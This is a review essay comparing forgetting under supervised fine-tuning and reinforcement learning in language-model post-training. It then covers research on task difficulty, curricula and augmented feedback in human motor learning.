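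A model that has learned less has usually forgotten less, so a fair comparison needs equal performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that reinforcement learning and SFT could reach. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed as models learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell substantially with SFT, most steeply after mathematics training. Larger models, at 7B and 14B, showed the same kind of trade-off after SFT on chemistry.

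One experiment tested what predicts forgetting, using a small network that classifies pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. For digits, any answer of the right parity counts as correct, so a picture of a 4 can be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The experiment then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In one SFT condition, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer.

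Suppose the starting network gives each correct answer a probability of 18% and each wrong one 2%. Two policies that are both perfect at the task can have very different KL divergences from this network, measured in the direction that preference training penalizes. The divergence is 0.11 for a policy that gives each correct answer 20%, and 1.71 for a policy that always answers 0.

Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the starting and trained networks, measured on the new task, and found that it followed a single curve. The curve explained 96% of the variation across methods and settings, while changes in the network's weights or internal activations explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. In the small network, SFT could beat reinforcement learning if its labels came from the perfect policy closest to the starting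 network. This suggests that the distribution the model learns matters, rather than the algorithm used to train it.

Their theoretical argument explains why training on a model's own responses should find a nearby solution. Let $S$ be the set of correct responses and $\pi_0(S)$ their total probability under the starting model $\pi_0$. For any policy $q$ that always answers correctly,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S).$$

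The last term is the same for every such policy. The closest one is therefore the starting model with its wrong responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. The target of each reinforcement learning step is this same solution, computed from the current policy, and the proof shows that repeated steps converge to the closest perfect policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. It also uses divergence in the direction of the usual penalty. Divergence in the opposite direction was the best predictor of forgetting, though the two predicted it almost equally well in the small network.

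The formula also gives a minimum shift. A model that is right half the time must shift by at least 0.7 to become perfect, and one that is right 1% of the time must shift by at least 4.6, so a hard task requires a large shift no matter who writes the responses.

### How recent a model's own responses must be

Unlike SFT, GRPO usually trains on responses from the current policy, penalizes drift, and weights each response by an advantage estimate (how much better the response scored than the others in its group). In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested which of these differences matters, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the penalty had little effect, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. To test the advantage estimate, they used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that works without one. The table shows results for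 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points. Each gain is followed by the average loss on other tasks, including safety tests.

| Trained task (gain / loss elsewhere) | SFT on a 70B model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

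REINFORCE learned much less arithmetic than SFT, so its low forgetting there proves little. But on knowledge questions, it gained almost as much as SFT without getting worse at other tasks. The remaining difference between the two is that REINFORCE uses on-policy data.

Chen and colleagues then tested how recently the training responses must have been generated. In one version of SFT, they sampled five responses to each prompt from the starting model and trained on the correct ones. This did not prevent forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained this way on knowledge questions, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the 70B model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. In another version, they sampled new responses from the current model at the start of each pass over the data. Two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on instruction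 following and knowledge, with little or no forgetting.

Training on the starting model's own correct responses failed, even though they are samples from the closest perfect policy and should be ideal according to the argument in *RL's Razor*. Five samples represent a distribution poorly, however, and two passes of SFT may teach the model those particular responses instead. The 1B model's divergence from its starting point was 39.3 after SFT, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy even with more passes. As in the semi-online DPO experiments, starting with responses close to the model didn't guarantee a good result when those responses stayed fixed.

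### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning by the direction of the KL divergence from the ideal policy $\pi^*$. SFT on samples from $\pi^*$ minimizes the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, while reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift minimizes the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Both measure distance from $\pi^*$, not from the starting model.

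Suppose the target puts 49.5% of its probability on each of two kinds of response, A and B, and 1% on a poor mixture of the two. One policy spreads its probability evenly over all three, while another puts 98% on A and 1% on each of the others.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Nearly all on A | 1.59 | 0.63 |

If A stands for old abilities and B for a new task, forward KL seems safer because it favors covering both. It averages over the target's responses, so it heavily penalizes missing B. Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so it mainly penalizes producing a poor mixture of A and B, and it tends to settle on one peak. Tajwar and colleagues had argued that such mode-seeking objectives move probability between responses faster.

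In simulations with bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that this intuition holds only for a policy with a single peak. By the time that policy had learned most of the new task, its overlap with the old abilities had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. They then gave the policy two peaks, one on the old abilities and one somewhat short of the new task. Reverse KL moved the second peak onto the new task and left the first largely intact. Forward KL took probability from the first peak to cover the new task, and overlap with the old abilities fell by 0.12. The two-peak case is probably more realistic, because a language model has many abilities before training. But even with two peaks, reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the new task was further from the second peak.

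The data also contribute to this reversal. SFT data usually contain only the new task. If the policy keeps a weight $\alpha$ on the old peak and the peaks barely overlap, the forward divergence includes the term $-\log(1-\alpha)$, which is zero only when $\alpha$ is zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the best solution then puts no weight on the old peak, and that mixing in some old data makes the best weight equal to the share of old data. The reverse objective, by contrast, has a target that includes the old behavior. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as on the direction of the divergence.

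DPO falls between the two. Its ideal policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, so it includes old behavior. But its loss covers only the pairs in the data, and Song and colleagues showed with a counterexample that it can fail to penalize drift elsewhere.

### Exceptions to the link with drift

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their own models, methods and tasks. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on every task, but divergences are hard to compare between tasks. After SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. After GRPO on arithmetic, it had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points.

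Drift is a useful warning sign, but its size alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets, even within a single comparison. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted almost equally by another measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

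The strongest challenge to the importance of on-policy data comes from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* by Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026). They studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. This let them change who wrote the responses while keeping the rest of training the same. They also varied the direction of the divergence and the learning rate. The main students were 1B Llama models, and the teachers were 8B Llama models.

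At the lower learning rate, the students' average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses mattered much less, and in a finer comparison of learning rates, the teacher's responses usually caused slightly less forgetting. With forward KL, the lower rate also gave nearly the best accuracy on the trained tasks, so the students could learn those tasks well without forgetting much.

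The form of supervision is a likelier explanation for the results in *RL's Razor* than a poor choice of learning rate, which can't fully explain them because Shenfeld and colleagues tried several rates for both SFT and reinforcement learning. In distillation, the student receives the teacher's full distribution at every token, even when the student wrote the response. But in the comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning, changing the source of the responses also changes what the model learns to imitate. On-policy data may protect old abilities mainly by changing what the model imitates.

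### Bringing outside responses closer

Some of the damage from SFT comes from individual tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies "confident conflicts", tokens where the model assigns high probability to one continuation but the training answer contains another. Responses sampled from the model rarely include such tokens. Ignoring them during SFT nearly eliminated forgetting, which is fairly direct evidence that likelihood distance contributes to it. Another option is to rewrite the answers before training so that they contain fewer of these tokens.

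In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with about 48,000 mathematics problems and replaced the original answers with the model's own where it could produce correct ones. The model first attempted each problem ten times. If any attempt was right, one correct solution replaced the original answer. Otherwise, the model was shown the original answer and tried ten times to solve the problem in its own words. If this failed too, the original stayed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the final data contained 28,752 of the model's own solutions, 11,620 retold answers and 7,634 originals.

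SFT on the original answers raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 21.7% to 23.2%, while SFT on the new data raised it to 30.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on the original answers lowered accuracy from 15.4% to 11.4%, while SFT on the new data raised it to 19.1%. Retelling brought answers only slightly closer to the model. For Qwen, retelling raised the answers' average log probability from −281 to −259, whereas replacing an original with the model's unaided solution raised it from −184 to −83. Zhao and colleagues evaluated only mathematics, so these results don't show whether the method reduces forgetting.

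In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting. They note that a model may assign a retold answer high probability just after reading the original, but low probability when it sees only the question, as it does during SFT. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate rewriter, a copy of the model with a small set of adjustable weights. The rewriter received a reward only if its rewrite passed a check of the answer and reasoning. The reward was larger if the rewrite was likely given the question alone, and if it differed from the other rewrites. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics tests and on general tests without mathematics.

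| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, math | Llama-3.2-3B, general | Mistral-7B, math | Mistral-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 45.2% | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| SFT on original answers | 21.8% | 37.3% | 15.4% | 32.8% |
| SFT on *Mind the Gap* data | 20.3% | 40.4% | 14.6% | 34.4% |
| SFT on the rewriter's answers | 21.1% | 43.2% | 16.5% | 37.6% |
| GRPO | 19.8% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 36.3% |

The rewriter preserved most of SFT's gain on Llama and exceeded it on Mistral, with less than half of SFT's loss on general tests. GRPO also caused forgetting, and Mistral lost 4.3 points. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for likelihood, Llama's general score fell from 43.2% to 39.4%, below the result for *Mind the Gap*. This is some of the best evidence that bringing responses closer reduces forgetting, because the answers still had to pass the same check.

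The rewriter also transferred to new subjects. After SFT on the original answers to medical questions, Llama scored 64.8% on medical questions and 35.6% on general tests. After SFT on answers from the rewriter, which was trained only on mathematics, Llama scored 63.9% and 43.2%. Training the rewriter took about 38 GPU-hours, over six times as long as the SFT, but developers can reuse the rewriter for the same model.

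### Harder and unfamiliar tasks

Keeping old abilities doesn't guarantee that new ones will generalize. Piskorz and colleagues tested generalization with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained students on puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. Students trained on their own responses were 10% to 15% more accurate on the harder puzzles than students trained on the teacher's responses, whichever direction of the divergence was used in training.

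The advantage didn't reliably last. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best results came from students that had trained on the teacher's responses, even though some had started near 0% on the harder task. Performance right after distillation was therefore a poor predictor of which model would learn most from further training.

Outside responses can also transfer habits unrelated to the task. When the teacher reasoned in Spanish, almost all the students began answering in Spanish, except those trained with reverse KL on their own responses, which mostly kept answering in English. This is probably because the teacher still gave reasonable probability to English continuations when a response began in English.

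*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forgetting after SFT depended on which model was learning. After training on answers from Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B-IT lost performance on more tests than Qwen3-14B-Base. The paper attributes this to the closer match between the two Qwen models. But Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so it may also have had more to lose. The Qwen model trained with SFT outperformed the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside its training data. The paper's theory allows for this, since SFT can teach strategies from the demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens successful strategies the model already has.

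### Preference pairs

SFT results may not apply to DPO. *Thomson* (2026) found that SFT could quickly damage general abilities even when the data were broad, while DPO on off-policy pairs was much more robust. But *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an experiment in which DPO on mixed preference data did more damage than SFT. Neither comparison varies how far the pairs are from the model.

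In their one test with preference pairs, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on the chemistry questions with SimPO, a relative of DPO, using GPT-4o's correct answers as chosen responses and an external model's incorrect answers as rejected ones. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct responses caused as little forgetting as GRPO. Training against incorrect responses therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities. But the researchers didn't run SimPO on pairs of the model's own responses, and SimPO has no reference model to limit drift.

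Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, compare near and far pairs more closely. They trained EuroLLM-9B in seven languages on its own responses and, separately, on those of aya-3B, a smaller model. The model supplying the responses wrote 64 for each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response was the preferred one, and the rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean, as Xiao and colleagues recommend. The table shows the published changes on tests of reading, knowledge, reasoning and grammar, averaged across the seven languages.

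| Training | EuroLLM's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 0.0 points | −6.8 points |
| DPO on the pair | +0.4 points | +0.2 points |

Which model wrote the responses made a large difference with SFT but almost none on average with DPO, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data. Their results show larger gains from EuroLLM's own pairs in some languages, but Danish improved more with aya-3B's. The two sets of pairs also differ in more than likelihood distance. Aya-3B scores lower than EuroLLM in all seven languages, and it wrote its responses at a much lower temperature, so the responses within each pair were probably more alike.

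DPO's resilience may be partly due to smaller updates, since its learning rate was one-fortieth of SFT's. It may also be because both responses in each pair came from the same model, so DPO's effects on their shared style should largely cancel. SFT has no rejected response to offset its pull toward that style. In *RL's Razor*, SimPO's effects on style may not have cancelled if its chosen and rejected responses differed in style, and its learning rates were also at least twice as high as DPO's in *CroCo*.

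Zhang and colleagues also tested EuroLLM on Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data. DPO on pairs of its own responses raised the average scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points, while SFT on translated answers lowered them by 5.2 to 8.2. In a small test on Danish, DPO on a fixed set of pairs improved the score by about 0.6 points. Online DPO, which uses fresher responses, stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score, though it had only 16 responses per prompt to choose from.

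## Task difficulty in human motor learning

Motor learning researchers don't rely on practice scores alone. They usually also give a later test, often after a day or more. This is either a retention test, without the help available in practice, or a transfer test, on a changed version of the task. A group that does better during practice can do worse on these tests. Barros (2010), in *The Effects of Practice Schedule and Self-Controlled Feedback Manipulations*, describes a 1979 experiment in which Shea and Morgan taught people three movement tasks. During practice, people who worked on one task at a time moved faster and made fewer errors than people who practiced all three in random order, but the random-order group did better on tests ten minutes or ten days later.

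The challenge point framework is an attempt to explain such reversals. In *Challenge Point*, Guadagnoli and Lee (2004) proposed that learning depends on how hard practice is for the particular learner, and suffers when practice is too easy or too hard. Random order makes practice harder, which helps if the task would otherwise be too easy.

### Difficulty as a source of information

Nominal difficulty depends only on the task. Juggling five balls is nominally harder than juggling three, whoever does it. Functional difficulty also depends on the learner's skill and the practice conditions, so three balls can be functionally harder for a beginner in a crowded room than five are for a professional.

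The framework connects difficulty to learning through information theory, in which a result is informative only if it reduces uncertainty. Suppose a novice and an expert throw a ball at a target, and each learns only whether the throw hit. If the chance of a hit is $p$, the average information in the result, in bits, is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The table uses made-up hit rates.

| Target | Novice's hit rate | Information for novice | Expert's hit rate | Information for expert |
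|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 90% | 0.47 bits | 99.9% | 0.01 bits |
| Middle | 50% | 1.00 bits | 99% | 0.08 bits |
| Far | 10% | 0.47 bits | 90% | 0.47 bits |

A throw at the near target gives the novice about 40 times as much information as it gives the expert, who already knows what will happen. The expert has to aim at the far target to get as much information from each throw as the novice gets from the near one.

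By this measure, a target that the novice almost always misses would be as uninformative as one the novice almost always hits. Similarly, a language model can make few preference pairs from its own attempts when nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail. But after a miss, the thrower also knows where the ball went and how the movement felt. Guadagnoli and Lee therefore assume that the available information keeps rising with difficulty, steeply for beginners but only at the highest levels of difficulty for experts.

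*An extended challenge-based framework for practice design in sports coaching* (Hodges and Lohse, 2021) depicts learning as an inverted U. Performance falls steadily as functional difficulty rises, while learning peaks where performance has begun to drop but hasn't collapsed. People can interpret only so much information at once, but that limit alone would only make learning level off as tasks got harder. Learning declines only if the excess information also interferes with learning, which the framework assumes it does.

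The task difficulty at which learning peaks rises as the learner improves. Practice makes the results of a familiar task more predictable, so the task becomes less informative, and it also increases how much information the learner can handle.

Hodges and Lohse apply this to the long jump. A novice is unsure how to carry out the run-up and take-off, and doesn't know what a good jump feels like. The novice already faces more uncertainty than they can resolve, so a coach might widen the take-off zone and direct attention to one part of the movement. An experienced jumper repeats the movement consistently and can predict the outcome, so the coach has to create uncertainty, for example by varying the length of the approach or showing the jumper on video where the foot landed relative to the board.

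Guadagnoli and Lee's framework predicts that practicing tasks in random order helps most when the tasks are simple and the learners are skilled. Barros notes that, as predicted, the benefits are less consistent for complex, real-world skills, which some novices learn better one task at a time. However, Guadagnoli and Lee built the framework partly to explain this pattern, so the pattern isn't an independent test of it.

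### Tests of the framework's predictions

The clearest supporting result comes from *Investigating the Combined Effects of Contextual Interference and Augmented Feedback*. Beginners and experienced people practiced either one task at a time with feedback after every trial, or tasks in random order with feedback that became less frequent. On tests 24 hours later, beginners had learned more from the easier practice and experienced people from the harder practice, as the framework predicts. But the design doesn't separate the effect of practice order from that of feedback.

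Lee, one of the framework's two originators, later helped run a test that went less well. In *Nominal and functional task difficulty in skill acquisition*, Sanli and Lee (2015) asked people to make quick finger movements toward a target. The movement was already familiar, so the task was to control it more precisely. The distance to the target set the nominal difficulty. Sanli and Lee varied functional difficulty by changing the order of the distances during practice. They predicted that an easier progression would help people with far targets and a harder one would help people with near targets.

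The two transfer tests gave different results. When people performed the movement alone, those who had practiced with far targets maintained their performance better over time. When they also had to do a second task, the groups that had practiced at an intermediate level of combined nominal and functional difficulty performed best. Only the second result resembles an inverted U. Sanli and Lee concluded that the framework in its current form doesn't accurately capture the relationship.

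Bootsma and colleagues (*The role of task difficulty in learning a visuomotor skill*, 2018) trained 36 young adults to trace a star seen in a mirror, a task that requires adapting a familiar movement to reversed vision. They set three levels of difficulty by changing the width of the star's outline. According to *Challenge Accepted* (Thomas, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 papers that used the framework, difficulty in this study affected speed and errors but not how much people learned or how well their learning transferred. A sample of 36 could have missed a moderate effect, but the result doesn't support a single best level of difficulty.

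Another way to test the framework is to set difficulty separately for each person. Wadden and colleagues (2019), in *Individualized Challenge Point Practice as a Method to Aid Motor Sequence Learning*, first found that people who improved more slowly while practicing key-press sequences tended to respond faster on a retention test. They then used each person's rate of improvement and starting performance to design three practice schedules, with low, moderate or high interference between tasks. The high-interference schedule gave the fastest responses at retention. Wadden and colleagues regard this as the optimal challenge, but they didn't test a harder schedule, so we can't tell whether more interference would have been too much. The experiment had only 14 participants and didn't compare the individualized schedules with ordinary random practice.

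Thomas and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Hodges and others (2021) taught 60 students to reach targets with a cursor. One group stopped practicing a target once they consistently made few errors on it, which gave them more time on the difficult ones. This group performed worse than the others 24 hours later, although the framework would seem to favor their approach, since an easy target provides little new information. Easy practice evidently helped people retain what they had learned, even when it taught them little that was new.

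### Raising difficulty gradually

Most of these tests involved movements that people could already make. Adapting a known movement to new circumstances differs from acquiring a new skill, such as riding a bicycle. Ludolph, Giese and Ilg (2017) explain in *Interacting Learning Processes during Skill Acquisition* that during adaptation the brain recalibrates its predictions of what a movement will do. Acquiring a skill extends what a person can do, and reward plays a larger part than in adaptation.

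Their own experiment combined the two. Thirty people spent 90 minutes learning to balance a virtual pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A trial counted as a success if the pole stayed up for 30 seconds. One group trained under simulated gravity of 3.5 m/s² throughout. The other started at 1.0 m/s², where the pole falls more slowly, and gravity rose by 0.1 after each success until it reached 3.5.

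People learning to balance a pole had their first success after a median of 2.8 minutes when gravity rose gradually and 24.2 minutes when it was constant. Each increase in gravity briefly made the gradual group's corrections later and their trials shorter, until they adapted. In the last five minutes, when gravity was the same for everyone, the gradual group still balanced the pole for longer.

In both groups, people who succeeded more often early on tended to perform better at the end. Ludolph and colleagues take this as evidence that early success is important, but people with a talent for the task would also succeed both early and late. A clearer reason for the gradual group's advantage is that the constant group had little successful behavior to build on for about the first third of the session. A language model that fails every attempt at a problem also lacks successes to build on. The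 experiment doesn't show that gradually increasing difficulty is better than constant practice at a moderate level, because the constant group practiced only at the maximum. It also had no delayed test, so the advantage might have disappeared by the next day.

### Adapting practice to the learner

The cart-pole experiment used a simple rule to increase the difficulty, but other researchers have used algorithms that choose the next task from the learner's results so far. *Interactive curriculum learning increases and homogenizes motor smoothness* (Sungeelee, Loriette and colleagues, 2024) tested this with wrist movements that steered a cursor through a curved channel, a task closer to refining a familiar movement than to learning a new one. Twelve people practiced on channel widths in random order. For another twelve, the number of trials at each width depended on how many errors they made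 there at the start. The last twelve followed a curriculum that favored the widths at which they were currently improving fastest.

The curriculum group spent less time than the error-based group on the narrowest channel and more on one of intermediate width. Someone who makes many errors on a task isn't necessarily learning much from it, and the algorithm took advantage of this.

The share of the movement that stayed inside the channel rose from 42% before practice to 55% immediately afterwards, with no significant difference between groups. By the next day it had fallen back to about its original level, so the improvement would have looked like learning if the experiment had ended on the first day. The groups also moved equally smoothly on the retention test. On transfer tests with different channel sizes and speeds, the curriculum group moved more smoothly than the other two groups but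 was not significantly more accurate.

In *Rowing Simulator Modulates Water Density to Foster Motor Learning* (2019), Basalp, Marchal-Crespo and colleagues studied novices learning to row, a complex new skill, over three days. Eight practiced in simulated water of constant density, and eight in water that varied between light and heavy. Both groups improved on the final retention and transfer tests, and the variable group had at most a possible advantage in consistency and speed control. The density followed a fixed random sequence, so the study tested varied practice rather than difficulty matched to skill.

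The most encouraging long-term result in the review by Thomas and colleagues is from a 2017 study by Gray, in which baseball players trained in a virtual environment that adjusted difficulty to their performance. They improved more than players who used a virtual environment without the adjustment, had regular batting practice or did no extra training. Over the next five years, they also had better batting records and reached higher levels of competition. These players already knew how to bat, so the result concerns improving an existing skill.

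### A curriculum based on estimated skill

An algorithm that follows visible performance can go wrong if performance doesn't reflect skill. Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, built a curriculum that estimates the underlying skill instead. Thirty-six people wore a hand exoskeleton that recorded the angles of 20 finger joints. A matrix $C$, different for each person, converted the joints' velocities $u$ into the velocity of a cursor on a screen:

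$$\dot{x} = Cu.$$

People had to discover by practice how to move their fingers so that the cursor reached one of four targets. The skill was new because nothing in ordinary life requires that mapping.

Twenty joints control only two directions of cursor movement, so many different finger movements have the same effect on the cursor. A person can reach a target with a habit that happens to work there, without understanding the mapping well enough to reach the others efficiently. Kamboj and colleagues therefore define skill by how closely the learner's internal estimate of the mapping, $\hat{C}$, matches the real one:

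$$\text{learning error} = \frac{\|C - \hat{C}\|}{\|C\|}.$$

$\hat{C}$ can't be observed directly, so the researchers inferred it from finger and cursor movements, using a mathematical model of how people learn, and updated the estimate during practice. The algorithm simulated possible sequences of the next four targets and favored those that should most improve skill and performance. In pilot tests it sometimes alternated between just two targets, which people found dull and tiring, so the researchers added some randomness.

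Twelve people practiced with this curriculum and twelve with random targets. For the remaining twelve, the next target was always the one with the worst recent results, based on distance from the target and straightness of the cursor's path. Everyone completed 480 trials. The model-based group brought the estimated learning error down to 0.2 in 109 fewer trials than the random group and 80 fewer than the performance-driven group. Kamboj and colleagues summarize these as gains of about 23% and 17%. (Their results section gives 27% instead of 23%, but 23% fits better with the other figures.)

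The model that chose the targets also estimated these gains in learning, so the straightness of the cursor's path is a more independent measure. Over the whole session, the model-based group's paths were significantly straighter than those of both other groups. The model-based group also reached the strictest of four straightness thresholds in about 50 trials, compared with 79 for the random group. The groups didn't differ significantly on the three looser thresholds, and the model-based group didn't reach any of the four significantly sooner than the performance-driven group.

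Even straightness is hard to compare, since the groups practiced different mixtures of targets. The performance-driven group's estimated skill rose faster than the random group's, but its paths were less straight overall, perhaps because its curriculum kept returning people to their worst targets. Kamboj and colleagues don't report a final test with the same targets for everyone, which would have avoided this problem, or a test on a later day, which would have shown what people retained. The researchers also could not assign people to all three groups at random, because they needed the random group's data to fit the model before the other groups took part.

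The cart-pole experiment had a similar complication. The gradual group's average trial length stayed almost constant throughout the session because the task became harder as they improved. Their progress became visible only when Ludolph and colleagues divided each trial's length by the time the pole would have stayed up with no one controlling it.

Learners can misjudge their own progress. Hodges and Lohse cite experiments in which people who practiced one task at a time expected to remember more than people who practiced the tasks in random order, but remembered less. Fluent practice feels like learning, but part of the fluency comes from repeating the same movement and disappears when the repetition stops.

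### Can the framework be wrong?

A serious objection to the challenge point framework is that it doesn't define challenge in a way researchers can measure beforehand. If hard practice fails to help, they can conclude that it was too hard, and if easy practice fails, that it was too easy. If two kinds of practice work equally well, they could suppose that both were equally challenging.

Barros taught 96 people three timed key-press sequences, either one at a time or in random order, with one of three feedback arrangements. After 24 hours, the six groups showed no differences. Barros suggested that different combinations of practice order and feedback can be similarly challenging. The groups also gave similar ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, which gives his suggestion some independent support. But similar ratings are weak evidence of similar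 challenge, because in the mirror-tracing experiment, ratings on the same questionnaire didn't differ between difficulty levels that clearly affected performance.

Many researchers have used the framework only to interpret their results afterwards. Thomas and colleagues screened 1,006 papers that mentioned it and kept 100, excluding papers for this reason among others. They recommend the framework highly, and write that every study that used it to design practice found a link to better learning. That claim is hard to reconcile with two studies in their own review, the mirror-tracing experiment and the one in which students stopped practicing easy targets.

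Researchers have proposed several measures of challenge. In a 2015 balance experiment by Akizuki and Ohashi, the least stable condition produced the largest changes in a saliva enzyme that responds to stress, and these changes closely tracked the questionnaire ratings. Other researchers ask athletes to rate a session's challenge from 0 to 10. In *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, Balasubramanian (2026) lists success rates, errors, the questionnaire and the saliva test as candidate measures, but treats challenge itself as not directly observable. His model of therapy after a stroke includes the hypothesis that challenge changes how much patients gain from their movements, which still needs a direct test. The 85% rule gives an exact target, but only for simple choices under specific assumptions.

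Hodges and Lohse defend the framework but revise it. They prefer an optimal zone to a single point, and accept that no simple percentage of successes is best for everyone. They add that errors can discourage people, so an informative level of difficulty may still make them practice less. They also argue that difficulty is more likely to help in competition if it resembles what competition demands, such as time pressure in a passing drill. They distinguish practice meant to improve a skill from practice meant to transfer it to competition or to maintain it, for which easier practice may be appropriate.

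These changes make the framework more useful to coaches but harder to refute. When difficult practice fails, researchers can now attribute the failure to practice that was outside the zone, discouraging, or too unlike the real task. Hodges and Lohse also connect challenge to prediction error, the difference between what a learner expects from a movement and what happens. This connection could make the framework easier to test if researchers measured those errors during practice and used them to predict scores on a later test.

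Some of its predictions can be tested without a scale of challenge. If the best difficulty rises with skill, then making practice harder should help experienced people more than beginners, wherever the peak is. Researchers can state that prediction in advance and check it with a delayed test. The experiment with beginners and experienced people found such a crossover, but Sanli and Lee's similar prediction about near and far targets failed.

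## Guidance and its withdrawal in human motor learning

A coach can also make practice easier by helping the learner, and must then decide how often to help and when to stop. Most research on this question concerns augmented feedback. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* (Fujii, Lulic and Chen, 2016) distinguishes two kinds: knowledge of results, which concerns the outcome, such as the score in a game of darts, and knowledge of performance, which concerns the movement itself, such as whether the elbow straightened enough. Either can be concurrent (during the movement) or terminal (after it). Physical guidance goes further than feedback, because a person or device moves the learner's limb or keeps it on course.

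The relative frequency of feedback is the share of practice trials that are followed by feedback. A coach who gives feedback on half the trials can alternate throughout or fade the feedback, giving it on nearly every trial at first and on few or none by the end.

### Testing without the help

Performance during practice with feedback reflects both what a person has learned and the feedback's immediate effect. A retention test separates the two by taking the feedback away from everyone. Researchers once judged feedback largely by how people performed while receiving it, and by that standard more feedback is better. In 1961, Bilodeau and Bilodeau considered it established that people don't improve without knowledge of results, improve steadily with it, and get worse when it stops.

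The test also needs a delay, because some improvements don't last. McKay (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, gives the example of professional baseball batters, who do better each time they face the same pitcher within a game but no better from one game to the next. Memory of a movement also keeps changing after practice. Practicing a second task within about four hours can interfere with that memory, and sleep seems to strengthen it. Most researchers therefore wait at least 24 hours before testing.

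However, a test without feedback isn't perfectly neutral. It is a new situation for people who had feedback on every trial, but people who had it on half the trials have already practiced without it. The groups' scores could therefore differ even if they had learned equally well. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning* (2007), think this explains some apparent effects of feedback on learning. A second test, with feedback restored for everyone, would help show whether the scores differ because of learning or familiarity with the test conditions.

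### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis, the idea that frequent feedback helps learners during practice but makes them dependent on it. Learners who get feedback on only some trials should therefore score worse during practice than those who get it on every trial, but retain the skill better. Researchers call this change in the direction of the effect a reversal.

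The main proposed mechanism is that learners who get constant feedback neglect their own senses. If a screen always shows the error, learners have little reason to notice how a good or bad attempt feels, so they can't detect errors without the screen. Trials without feedback make them pay attention to those sensations.

Frequent feedback may also encourage overcorrection. Suppose a golfer aims perfectly, but putts vary at random around the target with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the golfer adjusts aim after every putt to correct for the full miss, each new putt combines its own random error with a correction for the previous one, and the standard deviation rises to 14 cm. Without feedback, the golfer might have kept the original aim.

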